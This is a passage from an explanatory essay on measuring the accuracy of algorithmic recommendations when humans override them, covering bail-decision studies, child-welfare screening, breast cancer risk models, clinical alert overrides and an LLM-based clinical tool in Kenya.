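A million recommendations with the same percentages would give the same range. The economist Charles Manski introduced the classic bounds of this type in 1990, and Chen and colleagues build on them.

The naive figure, 92.3%, is close to the top of the range. Anyone who quotes it as the AI's accuracy is assuming that the rejected recommendations were correct as often as the followed ones. That would make about 203 of the 220 correct, but only 80 were. Accuracy of 92.3% among followed recommendations always lies 92.3% of the way from the worst case to the best, and the same holds for any other percentage. The higher the accuracy among followed recommendations, the closer the naive figure is to the highest value that the data allow.

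The range narrows a little under the mild assumption that the lender did no worse than someone choosing at random. The rejected recommendations then can't have been more accurate than the followed ones, so the upper limit becomes 92.3%. The lower limit stays at 72% because the lender may have been very good at spotting bad loans.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to narrow the range is to check some of the rejected recommendations. An audit sample is a random draw of both followed and rejected recommendations that someone checks independently. Suppose the auditor checks 10% of each:

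| | In the log | Audited | Correct in the audit | Estimated correct in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 780 | 78 | 72 | 720 |
| Rejected | 220 | 22 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 800 |

Each audited case stands for ten in the log, so 80 correct cases become 800, and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

The weights matter more if the auditor samples the two groups at different rates. An auditor who checks 50 recommendations from each group will find about 46 correct among the followed and 18 among the rejected, or 64% overall. That is too low, because rejected recommendations make up half of the audit but only 22% of the log. Each followed case should count for 15.6 (780 ÷ 50) and each rejected case for 4.4 (220 ÷ 50). This gives about 797 correct recommendations, which differs from 800 only because of rounding.

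With 100 checks split 78 to 22 between followed and rejected recommendations, the estimate would typically fall within about six points of the truth. Where the log already contains the outcomes of followed recommendations, as it does for loans, a company that audits only those is checking the group it already knows most about. If the auditor instead spends all 100 checks on the rejected recommendations, the margin shrinks to about one and a half points.

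Some rejected recommendations are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can run a line of code that a programmer turned down, and the panel in the Seoul hospital could judge overridden drug alerts from patients' records. A bank would have to audit rejected loans by lending to a random sample of applicants it had meant to refuse and accepting the losses. A court would have to release a random sample of the people its judges had decided to jail. Researchers have designed systems that make such exploratory decisions, but few courts would agree to use one.

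When it isn't possible to act just to learn the outcome, experts can guess what it would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach for models that predict whether patients will recover after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. The researchers measure a model's accuracy in the usual way for patients whose outcome is certain, and compare its predictions with experts' guesses for the rest.

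This lets an evaluator assess the model on patients whom the standard measures leave out, but it relies on experts' guesses rather than actual outcomes. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, the experts may share that pessimism, and the evaluator will then count the model's correct predictions of recovery as errors.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ, so a person whom one judge would have jailed may have gone free under another. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges using only outcomes that courts recorded. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges:

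| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and misbehaved | 18 | 10 |

Contraction starts with the 90 people whom Judge A released. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the 20 riskiest. That leaves 70, the same number that Judge B released. If 11 of the 20 removed misbehaved, 7 of the remaining 70 did. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices then lead to 7 cases of misconduct, compared with 10 for Judge B's.

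This works because the analyst only ever moves people from release to detention. Their behavior after release was observed, so the analyst can work out what jailing them would have prevented without guessing. But contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that would release more than 90% of defendants, because there are no such observations for the last ten people.

The comparison assumes that defendants are assigned to judges at random. If Judge A mostly handled minor offences, the algorithm would start with an easier group than Judge B had, and would look better than it is. Contraction also needs a lenient judge who has decided a lot of cases, because with 100 defendants each, the gap between 7 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

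A subtler problem is that contraction counts all ten people whom Judge A detained as detained by the algorithm too, although the algorithm might have released some of them. If Judge A detained them because of something the judge saw in court, the algorithm's results benefit from information it did not have. The distortion is small when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone and large otherwise.

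Real judges may not be lenient enough. Leslie, an economist at Brigham Young University, cites a 1932 study of New Jersey trial judges who were randomly assigned convicted defendants. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of their defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. That 24-point difference gives plenty of room to compare judges. These were sentences, not bail decisions, but if bail decisions followed the same pattern, a third of the outcomes would be missing even for the most lenient judge.

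In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. They simulated letting an algorithm decide whom to release, and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These large effects made the study a standard argument for algorithmic bail decisions. But both simulated policies would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the size of the gains depends on how those people would have behaved. Contraction supports the narrower finding that an algorithm can do better than some judges when it chooses whom to detain from the people a more lenient judge released. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later extended the approach to immigration detention.

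Chen and colleagues study how much can be learned in principle from differences between judges. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Random assignment makes this reasonable. However, they find that an instrumental variable alone isn't enough to calculate the overall misconduct rate exactly. The extra people whom a lenient judge releases must also be, on average, as risky as defendants in general.

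This can fail badly, as the two judges above show. Judge A released 20 more people than Judge B and had 8 more cases of misconduct, a rate of 40% among the extra releases. Those people were riskier than average, as you would expect if judges release the safest people first. If they were typical, 40% of all defendants would misbehave, but the total could be at most 28 out of 100, even if all ten people Judge A jailed would have misbehaved.

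Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind an exact answer too strong, and derive bounds for when those assumptions fail. Judge A's record alone limits the overall misconduct rate to between 18% and 28%, and Judge B's to between 10% and 40%. Because cases are assigned at random, both ranges should contain the same true rate, apart from chance differences between the two groups. The rate therefore lies between 18% and 28%, and the record of Judge B, the stricter judge, does not narrow that range. Some economists go further and extrapolate from the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

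### Cases that nobody would release

Comparing judges does not help with defendants whom every judge detains. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of getting a recorded outcome. Cases that experts find obvious may have no such chance. A model trained on the remaining cases has to extrapolate to these, and may make confident but wrong predictions where any expert would find the decision easy.

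They trust the experts' judgment when the experts agree. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they fill in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. They can then reweight the other cases in the usual way, though this still assumes that no private information affected those decisions.

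They tried this on reports made to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The model predicts whether the county will place the child outside the home within two years, but the data contain this outcome only for reports the workers chose to investigate.

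On the real data, the change made no difference to overall performance. Few reports were of a kind that workers almost always dismissed, and the ordinary model already rated those as low risk. In a second, partly artificial dataset, the ordinary model did much worse, and this was visible only when the test included the filled-in cases. But the researchers had built that dataset so that the workers' confident dismissals were always correct, so the result shows only that the method works when those dismissals are correct.

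The later *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses the practical objection that apparent agreement among workers could be one person's habit. Usually only one worker assesses each report, and assignment isn't random, since someone on night shifts gets different calls. The researchers therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and they rely only on predictions that would barely change.

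They also use agreement because placement outside the home is a narrow measure of risk. Some children are in danger but can be helped without separating the family. By learning from reports that workers consistently investigated, the new model became significantly more precise at identifying high-risk children whom the placement measure missed.

A harder objection is that experts can agree and be wrong. If every call worker underestimated the danger to children in wealthy families, the method would record those children as safe. A model trained on these records would learn the same mistake, and a test against the same records would count the mistake as correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the recorded data can't show whether experts who agree are right. They suggest comparing the experts' decisions across demographic groups, which may reveal a shared bias but can't rule one out.

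I would trust expert agreement more when it comes from a rule or an unmistakable sign than when it comes from similar training and habits.

### Facts from outside the record

Sometimes an outside source gives the outcome rate for a whole population, including people whose outcomes were not observed. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses such a rate to predict breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% of them had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed. National statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. The test results alone could not have provided that figure.

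Balachandar and colleagues build this total into their model as a "prevalence constraint". They add an "expertise constraint", which assumes that some features affect who gets tested only through disease risk. A woman's height, for instance, may relate to her cancer risk, but a doctor has no other reason to consider it when ordering a mammogram. Such features help the model separate differences in risk from differences in access to testing.

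Without the prevalence constraint, the model learned that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who get a mammogram tend to have a particular reason for it and are at higher risk than other women their age. With the constraint, which made the model match the national rate, it learned that risk keeps rising with age.

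To test the predictions for untested women, the researchers looked at those who came back for a later visit. Of the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is good evidence that the model can rank untested women by risk, though not that its risk estimates are the right size. Both rates are above the 1% implied for all untested women, perhaps because the women were older by then, or because those who return for a visit are a selected group.

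## Do human overrides improve on the AI?

Courts and hospitals usually let a person overrule the AI, in the hope that the person will catch its mistakes. The argument for this discretion has three premises:

1. People have private information.
2. They override the AI because of that information.
3. The information improves their decisions by more than their own mistakes and inconsistency worsen them.

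People can have information that an algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges read a report on each defendant that includes information the city's algorithm doesn't use: a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and sometimes a note from a court officer saying, for example, that the defendant is a threat to a witness.

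The other two premises are less secure. A judge may rank defendants by risk just as the algorithm does, and override it only because they want to jail more people than it recommends. Some of what a judge knows, such as what the defendant looks like or whether the local football team won that week, might affect the decision without predicting anything.

Two bail studies have tested the argument, and their results seem to contradict each other. Angelova and colleagues find that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm would, but Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the Dane County study, find that the algorithm would do worse than the judge.

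### Holding the release rate fixed

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release for 84.5% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

Outcomes after the overrides don't show whether judges improved on the algorithm. Of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice, 29% missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released on its advice. This difference shows only that the algorithm can tell risky defendants from safer ones. The judges may still have picked out the safest people in the risky group, and 71% of the people they picked neither missed court nor were arrested again. Judges also refused to release 3,784 defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so there are no outcomes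 to check for them.

Angelova and colleagues therefore ask how many people would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released as many defendants as the judge did. If a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, the researchers compare misconduct among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will have released the same 80 people, so the difference is zero. Misconduct can differ between the two groups only if the judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky.

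Fixing the number of releases also means we don't have to decide whether it is worse to release someone who misbehaves or to jail someone who would have behaved. If the judge releases one more person who misbehaves, someone who would have behaved must be in jail instead, so the two kinds of error rise and fall together.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The judge will have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimate these outcomes using differences between judges. The court runs day and night with about 60 judges on a rota, so the judge a defendant gets depends on the time of arrest. Among people arrested at similar times, the assignment is close to random, or "quasi-random" as economists call it, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants.

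Suppose three of these judges have the following records:

| | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 12% |
| Judge B | 80% | 13% |
| Judge C | 90% | 14% |

Misconduct rises by one point for every ten points of leniency. If that pattern continues, the rate would be 15% for a judge who released everyone, so 15% is the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail. To estimate the rate for the algorithm's 80, the researchers repeat this using only defendants with scores below the matching cutoff.

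Unlike contraction, extrapolation covers even the people whom the most lenient judge jailed, but it assumes that the pattern continues. In this city it doesn't have to continue very far, since the most lenient judges released over 95% of defendants. The result still depends heavily on that assumption. With only best-case and worst-case guesses about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

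### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The 90% figure stays high under other assumptions and measures of misconduct. It is at least 87% if the researchers extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge and then assume the best or worst about everyone else. It is 91% if they weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 76% if they count only missed court dates.

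The comparison with random release is much less reliable. The 70% figure rises to 92% if the researchers fit a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and falls to 41% if they don't adjust for differences between shifts. It falls to 20% if they count only missed court dates.

The conclusion that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm is safer than the conclusion that most did worse than chance. Among released defendants, 15.9% misbehaved, and the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. Since judges jailed 17% of defendants, a rough calculation shows that both figures can be right only if about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. That would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released, and so did worse than chance. This is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and adding one point to it raises the figure for jailed defendants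 to about 15%, almost the same as for released ones.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10% exactly, so Angelova and colleagues separate the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group is somewhat broader than the 10%. It handled about a fifth of the cases and had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm would have had. The low-skill group had 3.5 points more than the algorithm would have had.

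High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records, but they used private information differently. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so departing from their usual pattern improved only the high-skill judges' decisions.

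Some of these influences are visible in the data. An out-of-state address barely predicts misconduct, but it made low-skill judges about 9 percentage points less likely to release someone, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. After low-skill judges heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

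Years of experience, a law degree and party registration did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be high-skill, but the researchers tested several characteristics, and this difference is no longer statistically significant when they include all of them at once. The differences between judges seem to be more than luck. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate relative to the algorithm was one point higher in the first half of their cases, it was, on average, 0.69 points higher in the second half.

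However, better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' results. They ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often than the others and supervision 13 points more often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges may have improved defendants' behavior in addition to choosing well whom to release.

So for some judges, but not most, private information improved their overrides more than noise worsened them. A court would struggle to limit overrides to these judges because it can't reliably identify them.

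### Showing the recommendation in half of the cases

All the judges in that city could see the algorithm's advice, so the study doesn't show whether the advice helped them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial, which was designed to find out. Court staff scored every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout had the risk scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history they were based on.

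The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it. The court sees the first kind but never the second. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial still reveals how the printout changes both. Here is a made-up example:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, then misbehaved | 190 | 180 |
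| Released on a signature, then behaved | 560 | 580 |
| Cash bail, so the answer is unknown | 250 | 240 |

The number of people who get cash bail needlessly follows from a subtraction:

```
needless cash bail = everyone who would behave if released on a signature
                     − those released on a signature who did behave
```

If 700 people in each group would behave, needless cash bail falls from 140 cases to 120. If 750 would, it falls from 190 to 170. Nobody knows how many would behave, but random assignment makes the number the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the drop is 20 either way. Visible errors also fall by 10, so the AI prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases. The trial can measure this three-point drop in the judge's error rate, but not whether the rate fell, for example, from 33% to 30% or from 38% to 35%.

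This requires that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores. It also requires that printouts in earlier cases not influence decisions in later cases. If the judge learned how the tool tends to score defendants and applied that without the printout, the two groups would become more alike and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

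Working out how the tool would do alone is harder, because a judge made every decision. When the judge and the tool agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the difference in their error rates. When they disagree, the outcome can't be checked only if the tool recommends a signature and the judge imposes cash bail. Such cases were 9.4% of the total without the printout and 7.4% with it. Each could count for or against the tool, so with the printout, the difference in error rates has a range up to about 15 percentage points wide (twice 7.4).

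### The advice changed decisions but not accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation 30.1% of the time. These weren't overrides, since the judge hadn't seen the recommendation. With the printout, the decision differed 24.5% of the time, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

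The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the printout. The printout seems to have changed who got cash bail rather than how many people did. It did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. There was also no sign that the judge became better at choosing when to override the tool, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in those where it recommended a signature, which were analyzed separately.

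*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers all 30 months of cases and has similar results. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 58% were released on a signature in the group without the printout, compared with 45% in the group with it. But 28% of all defendants in the printout group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

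Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. The tool's scores did little to separate people who would misbehave from those who wouldn't, and only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of cash bail. The weak effect of bail could explain why crime didn't fall. But the judge's accuracy depends on what people would do if released on a signature, so poor scores are a better explanation for why it didn't improve, and the weak effect of bail can't explain it.

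Ben-Michael and colleagues also find that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge, with no significant difference in how many people misbehaved after release on a signature. They describe the tool as less accurate, but for new crimes that depends on how someone weighs the two errors. The judge is clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released on a signature. If the two are equally bad, the data don't show whether the judge or the tool is better. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting, and Ben-Michael and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that it did significantly worse on missed court dates and violent crime even with equal weights.

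They also tried Llama 3, an open language model far weaker than those of late 2026. It had the same facts about each defendant as the tool had, and it too was harsher than the judge.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference may be how strict the algorithm was. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A tool that strict will usually produce more needless cash bail than the judge, even if it is better at ranking people by risk. Suppose 25 out of 100 defendants would misbehave if released on a signature:

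| Per 100 defendants | Judge | AI at its own cutoff | AI at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25 | 36 | 25 |
| Needless cash bail | 17 | 23 | 15 |
| Released on a signature, then misbehaved | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| Total errors | 34 | 35 | 30 |

The judge does slightly better than the AI in Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison, which keeps the AI at its own cutoff, and the gap widens if needless cash bail counts as the worse error. Imai and colleagues had already concluded from the same trial that the tool's recommendations might be too severe unless new crimes are given very great weight. The AI does better in Angelova and colleagues' comparison. Strictness had little to do with that result, since the algorithm would have released 84.5% of defendants in the city they studied and the judges released 83%.

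The Dane County result therefore shows that the judge did better than the tool as the county had set it up. It doesn't show that the judge was better at telling who was risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works for any rule that a computer can apply to the recorded facts, so it could use the same data to test a more lenient version of the tool, one that recommends cash bail in 25% of cases.

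The tools also differed in quality. The city in Angelova's study developed its own tool, tested it on local defendants, and updated it several times. Its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine learning model did. Dane County used a tool designed for use anywhere in the United States, and it seems to have worked poorly there.

The Dane County judge probably had better private information too. In the city Angelova studied, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video, usually lasted under five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, observed that Dane County hearings were also short, at three to seven minutes. But the court official in charge read a police officer's sworn account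 of the incident and heard from both a prosecutor and a public defender, who might mention the defendant's job or family.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, which allowed them to find a skilled minority. Ben-Michael and colleagues report results for "the judge" as a whole, which could hide similar differences between individuals. The outcomes also differ. Angelova and colleagues combine missed court dates with new arrests, while Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly present results for new crimes. This difference probably matters less, because each team's conclusion changed little when it used other outcomes.

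Finally, the studies differ in how much they assume. Angelova and colleagues get precise figures by assuming that the pattern across judges extends to people those judges jailed. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume much less, but they get only a range for the tool alone, and it often includes zero. This difference could be enough to explain why the two studies reach different conclusions, even if both sets of assumptions hold, though neither study tests this.

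### Hiring managers and doctors

Evidence from outside the courts is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often made worse hires overall. If overrides usually reflected good private information, those managers should have made better hires. Among the bail judges, override rates had no significant relationship with skill, so a high override rate isn't a reliable sign of bad judgment in every setting.

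The same question applies when doctors depart from written guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues studied guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors have strong reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

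Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions made them more likely to be right on average only if they also had contextual information about the case. Without it, a radiologist has little private information to weigh against the AI's prediction.

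## What an override of a clinical alert records

Doctors override the warnings in their prescribing software far more often than the bail judges overrode their algorithms. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which the override rate ranged from 46% to 96%. In Seoul, Park and colleagues expected the alerts that physicians often overrode to be less relevant, so they audited 20 kinds of them.

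The conclusion follows only if clinicians read the alert, weighed it against what they knew about the patient, reached the right answer, and recorded their real decision and reason. There is evidence against each of these assumptions.

### From the trigger to the order

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed alerts through every step at 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, a window suggested a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked. Before continuing, the doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit, or override it and pick a reason from a list. Accepting only moved the orders to a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them.

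In the log, these alerts look ineffective. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. They moved the blood test to the basket after 28% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so only about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed order.

But the alerts were part of a randomised trial, in which the software ran without showing alerts to a comparison group of doctors. Doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the comparison group. Many doctors had apparently followed the advice later, through the ordinary ordering screen. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would first repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before prescribing, and the alert had appeared before the visit began. One doctor typed, "Never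 met him yet." The log counted these postponed decisions as overrides.

Logs can also overstate acceptance. In Seoul, physicians withdrew an order after an alert and then placed it again. In the kidney trial, some acceptances seem to have been accidental. In four cases, a doctor apparently signed for a drug by mistake, and the error was discovered when the patient got in touch.

### Five seconds per alert

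*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Four out of five alerts warned of a duplicate drug. For example, a doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of these warnings.

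Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many irrelevant alerts that they start to overlook important ones. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large hospital system where inpatient staff got 53,106 pop-up alerts a month, which took about 71 hours of their time. That averages just under five seconds per alert, long enough to recognise a familiar warning but not to check a patient's records.

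Clinicians can also read an alert without weighing it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same as for milder ones. They may have stopped distinguishing between the alerts, or nearly all the alerts may have been false alarms. The override rate can't show which. The alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of about 11 each, so a single judgment that a patient tolerates a drug could appear in the log many times.

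Some evidence suggests that doctors are selective about which alerts they override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians in an emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most critically ill patients and 69% for the least ill. In the kidney trial, one doctor's comment on an override was "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had once had a dangerous swelling from the type of drug the alert recommended. That doctor had clearly read the alert and had private information.

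The override rate also depends on how hard it is to override, as in the experiment with emission figures. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system stopped 97% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Some of this difference probably reflects how serious the problems were.

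### Reasons that explain nothing

Many systems ask for a reason when someone overrides an alert. In Riyadh, doctors chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" from the menu for 37.7% of overrides, and "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, for another 43%. They rarely typed a reason of their own, and 68% of the typed entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

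Other override reasons are promises by the clinician to do something, such as monitor the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates at a group of primary care practices in the Boston area. Reviewers judged 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate, mainly according to which drugs the clinician had combined. In 121 of these, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the charts showed that the monitoring took place in only 43 of the 121.

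Clinicians did what was required in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share of appropriate overrides from 68% to 43%. But a poorly explained override can still be a sound decision. For 70 of 80 overrides in which clinicians had chosen "other" and written nothing, the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes.

### What reviewers think of the overrides

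The usual way to find out whether overrides were right is for pharmacists or doctors to read a sample of the patients' charts. The individual studies that Poly and colleagues list give these ranges, which differ in places from those in the review's abstract:

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
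| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Patient's age | 14% to 57% |

So a high override rate can occur with good alerts or bad ones. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that clinicians overrode 78% of warnings about drugs and kidney function, but only 29% of the overrides it sampled were appropriate. Two thirds of that sample came from frequent overriders, so the appropriate share of all overrides may be higher. Slight and colleagues also sampled frequent overriders in the same records system, but the appropriate share they found for drug interaction alerts was more than twice the 29% found for kidney warnings.

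The ranges are too wide to come only from differences in how well doctors decide. In one intensive care study, reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, while in another, they judged 82% appropriate. The reviewers probably used different standards, or the software gave different kinds of warning. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but that only means they applied the same standard.

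A doctor may be right to override an alert even when it followed the software's rules. Two pharmacists in Riyadh reviewed 307 overridden alerts and judged that 246 had followed the rules and that doctors had been right to override 244 of the 307. At least 183 alerts, or 60%, therefore met both conditions. For example, all 40 egg allergy alerts in the sample had followed the rules, and doctors were right to override 38 of them. An engineer looking for faulty rules would find little wrong with these alerts, though they were of little use to the doctors who received them.

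In this sample, 79.5% of the overrides were appropriate, but the pharmacists had reviewed roughly equal numbers of overrides for common and rare alert types. Duplicate drug warnings made up 12% of the sample and 79% of all overrides in the log. Weighting each type by its number of overrides in the log raises the figure to about 87%. Allergy warnings have little effect on this average because they are rare, but they are potentially the most serious. Only 62% of overrides of ordinary drug allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 43% of overrides in a separate "new drug allergy" category were.

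### The accepted alerts

Suppose doctors override 90 out of 100 alerts, and reviewers judge 60% of the overrides appropriate:

| | Alert was right | Alert was unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Accepted | Unknown | Unknown | 10 |

Of the 90 overridden alerts, the review finds that 54 were unhelpful and 36 were warnings that doctors wrongly dismissed. Counting every override as a bad alert would therefore include those 36 valid warnings. Some of the 54 may also have been useful, since reviewers often approve an override because the doctor promised to monitor the patient, and the alert may have prompted that promise.

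The review doesn't cover the ten accepted alerts, so anywhere from 36 to 46 of the 100 alerts could have been right. The doctors wrongly dismissed 36 warnings, but they may also have followed as many as ten unhelpful ones, for example by withholding a drug that the patient needed, and those mistakes would look like successes in the log.

Reviews of medication alerts rarely cover this second kind of error. Poly and colleagues included only studies that evaluated overrides. The Seoul audit, which sampled both kinds of alert, is an exception. The panel found that physicians had responded inappropriately to 23 alerts, dismissing 15 relevant ones and following eight irrelevant ones. A review of overrides alone would have missed those eight, about a third of the errors.

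Reviewers can also judge alerts independently of how doctors responded to them. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, mostly high-severity ones, and rated 82.7% as correct in content. A correct alert isn't always useful for the patient, as the egg allergy alerts show.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Language models can comment on a whole consultation instead of a single prescription. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied one such tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

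In the first version, from 2024, clinicians clicked a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen outputs, whether or not clinicians had used the advice. The team gave 85 of them one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale and found none harmful. It also noted many cases where clinicians had ignored correct advice.

A larger review of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. Physicians assessed 1,469 outputs from a random sample, again including advice that clinicians didn't use, and judged 115 (7.8%) potentially harmful. At that rate, an audit of 100 outputs would almost certainly have found several, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. The larger review also covered only one of the tool's several modes, which may explain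 some of the difference.

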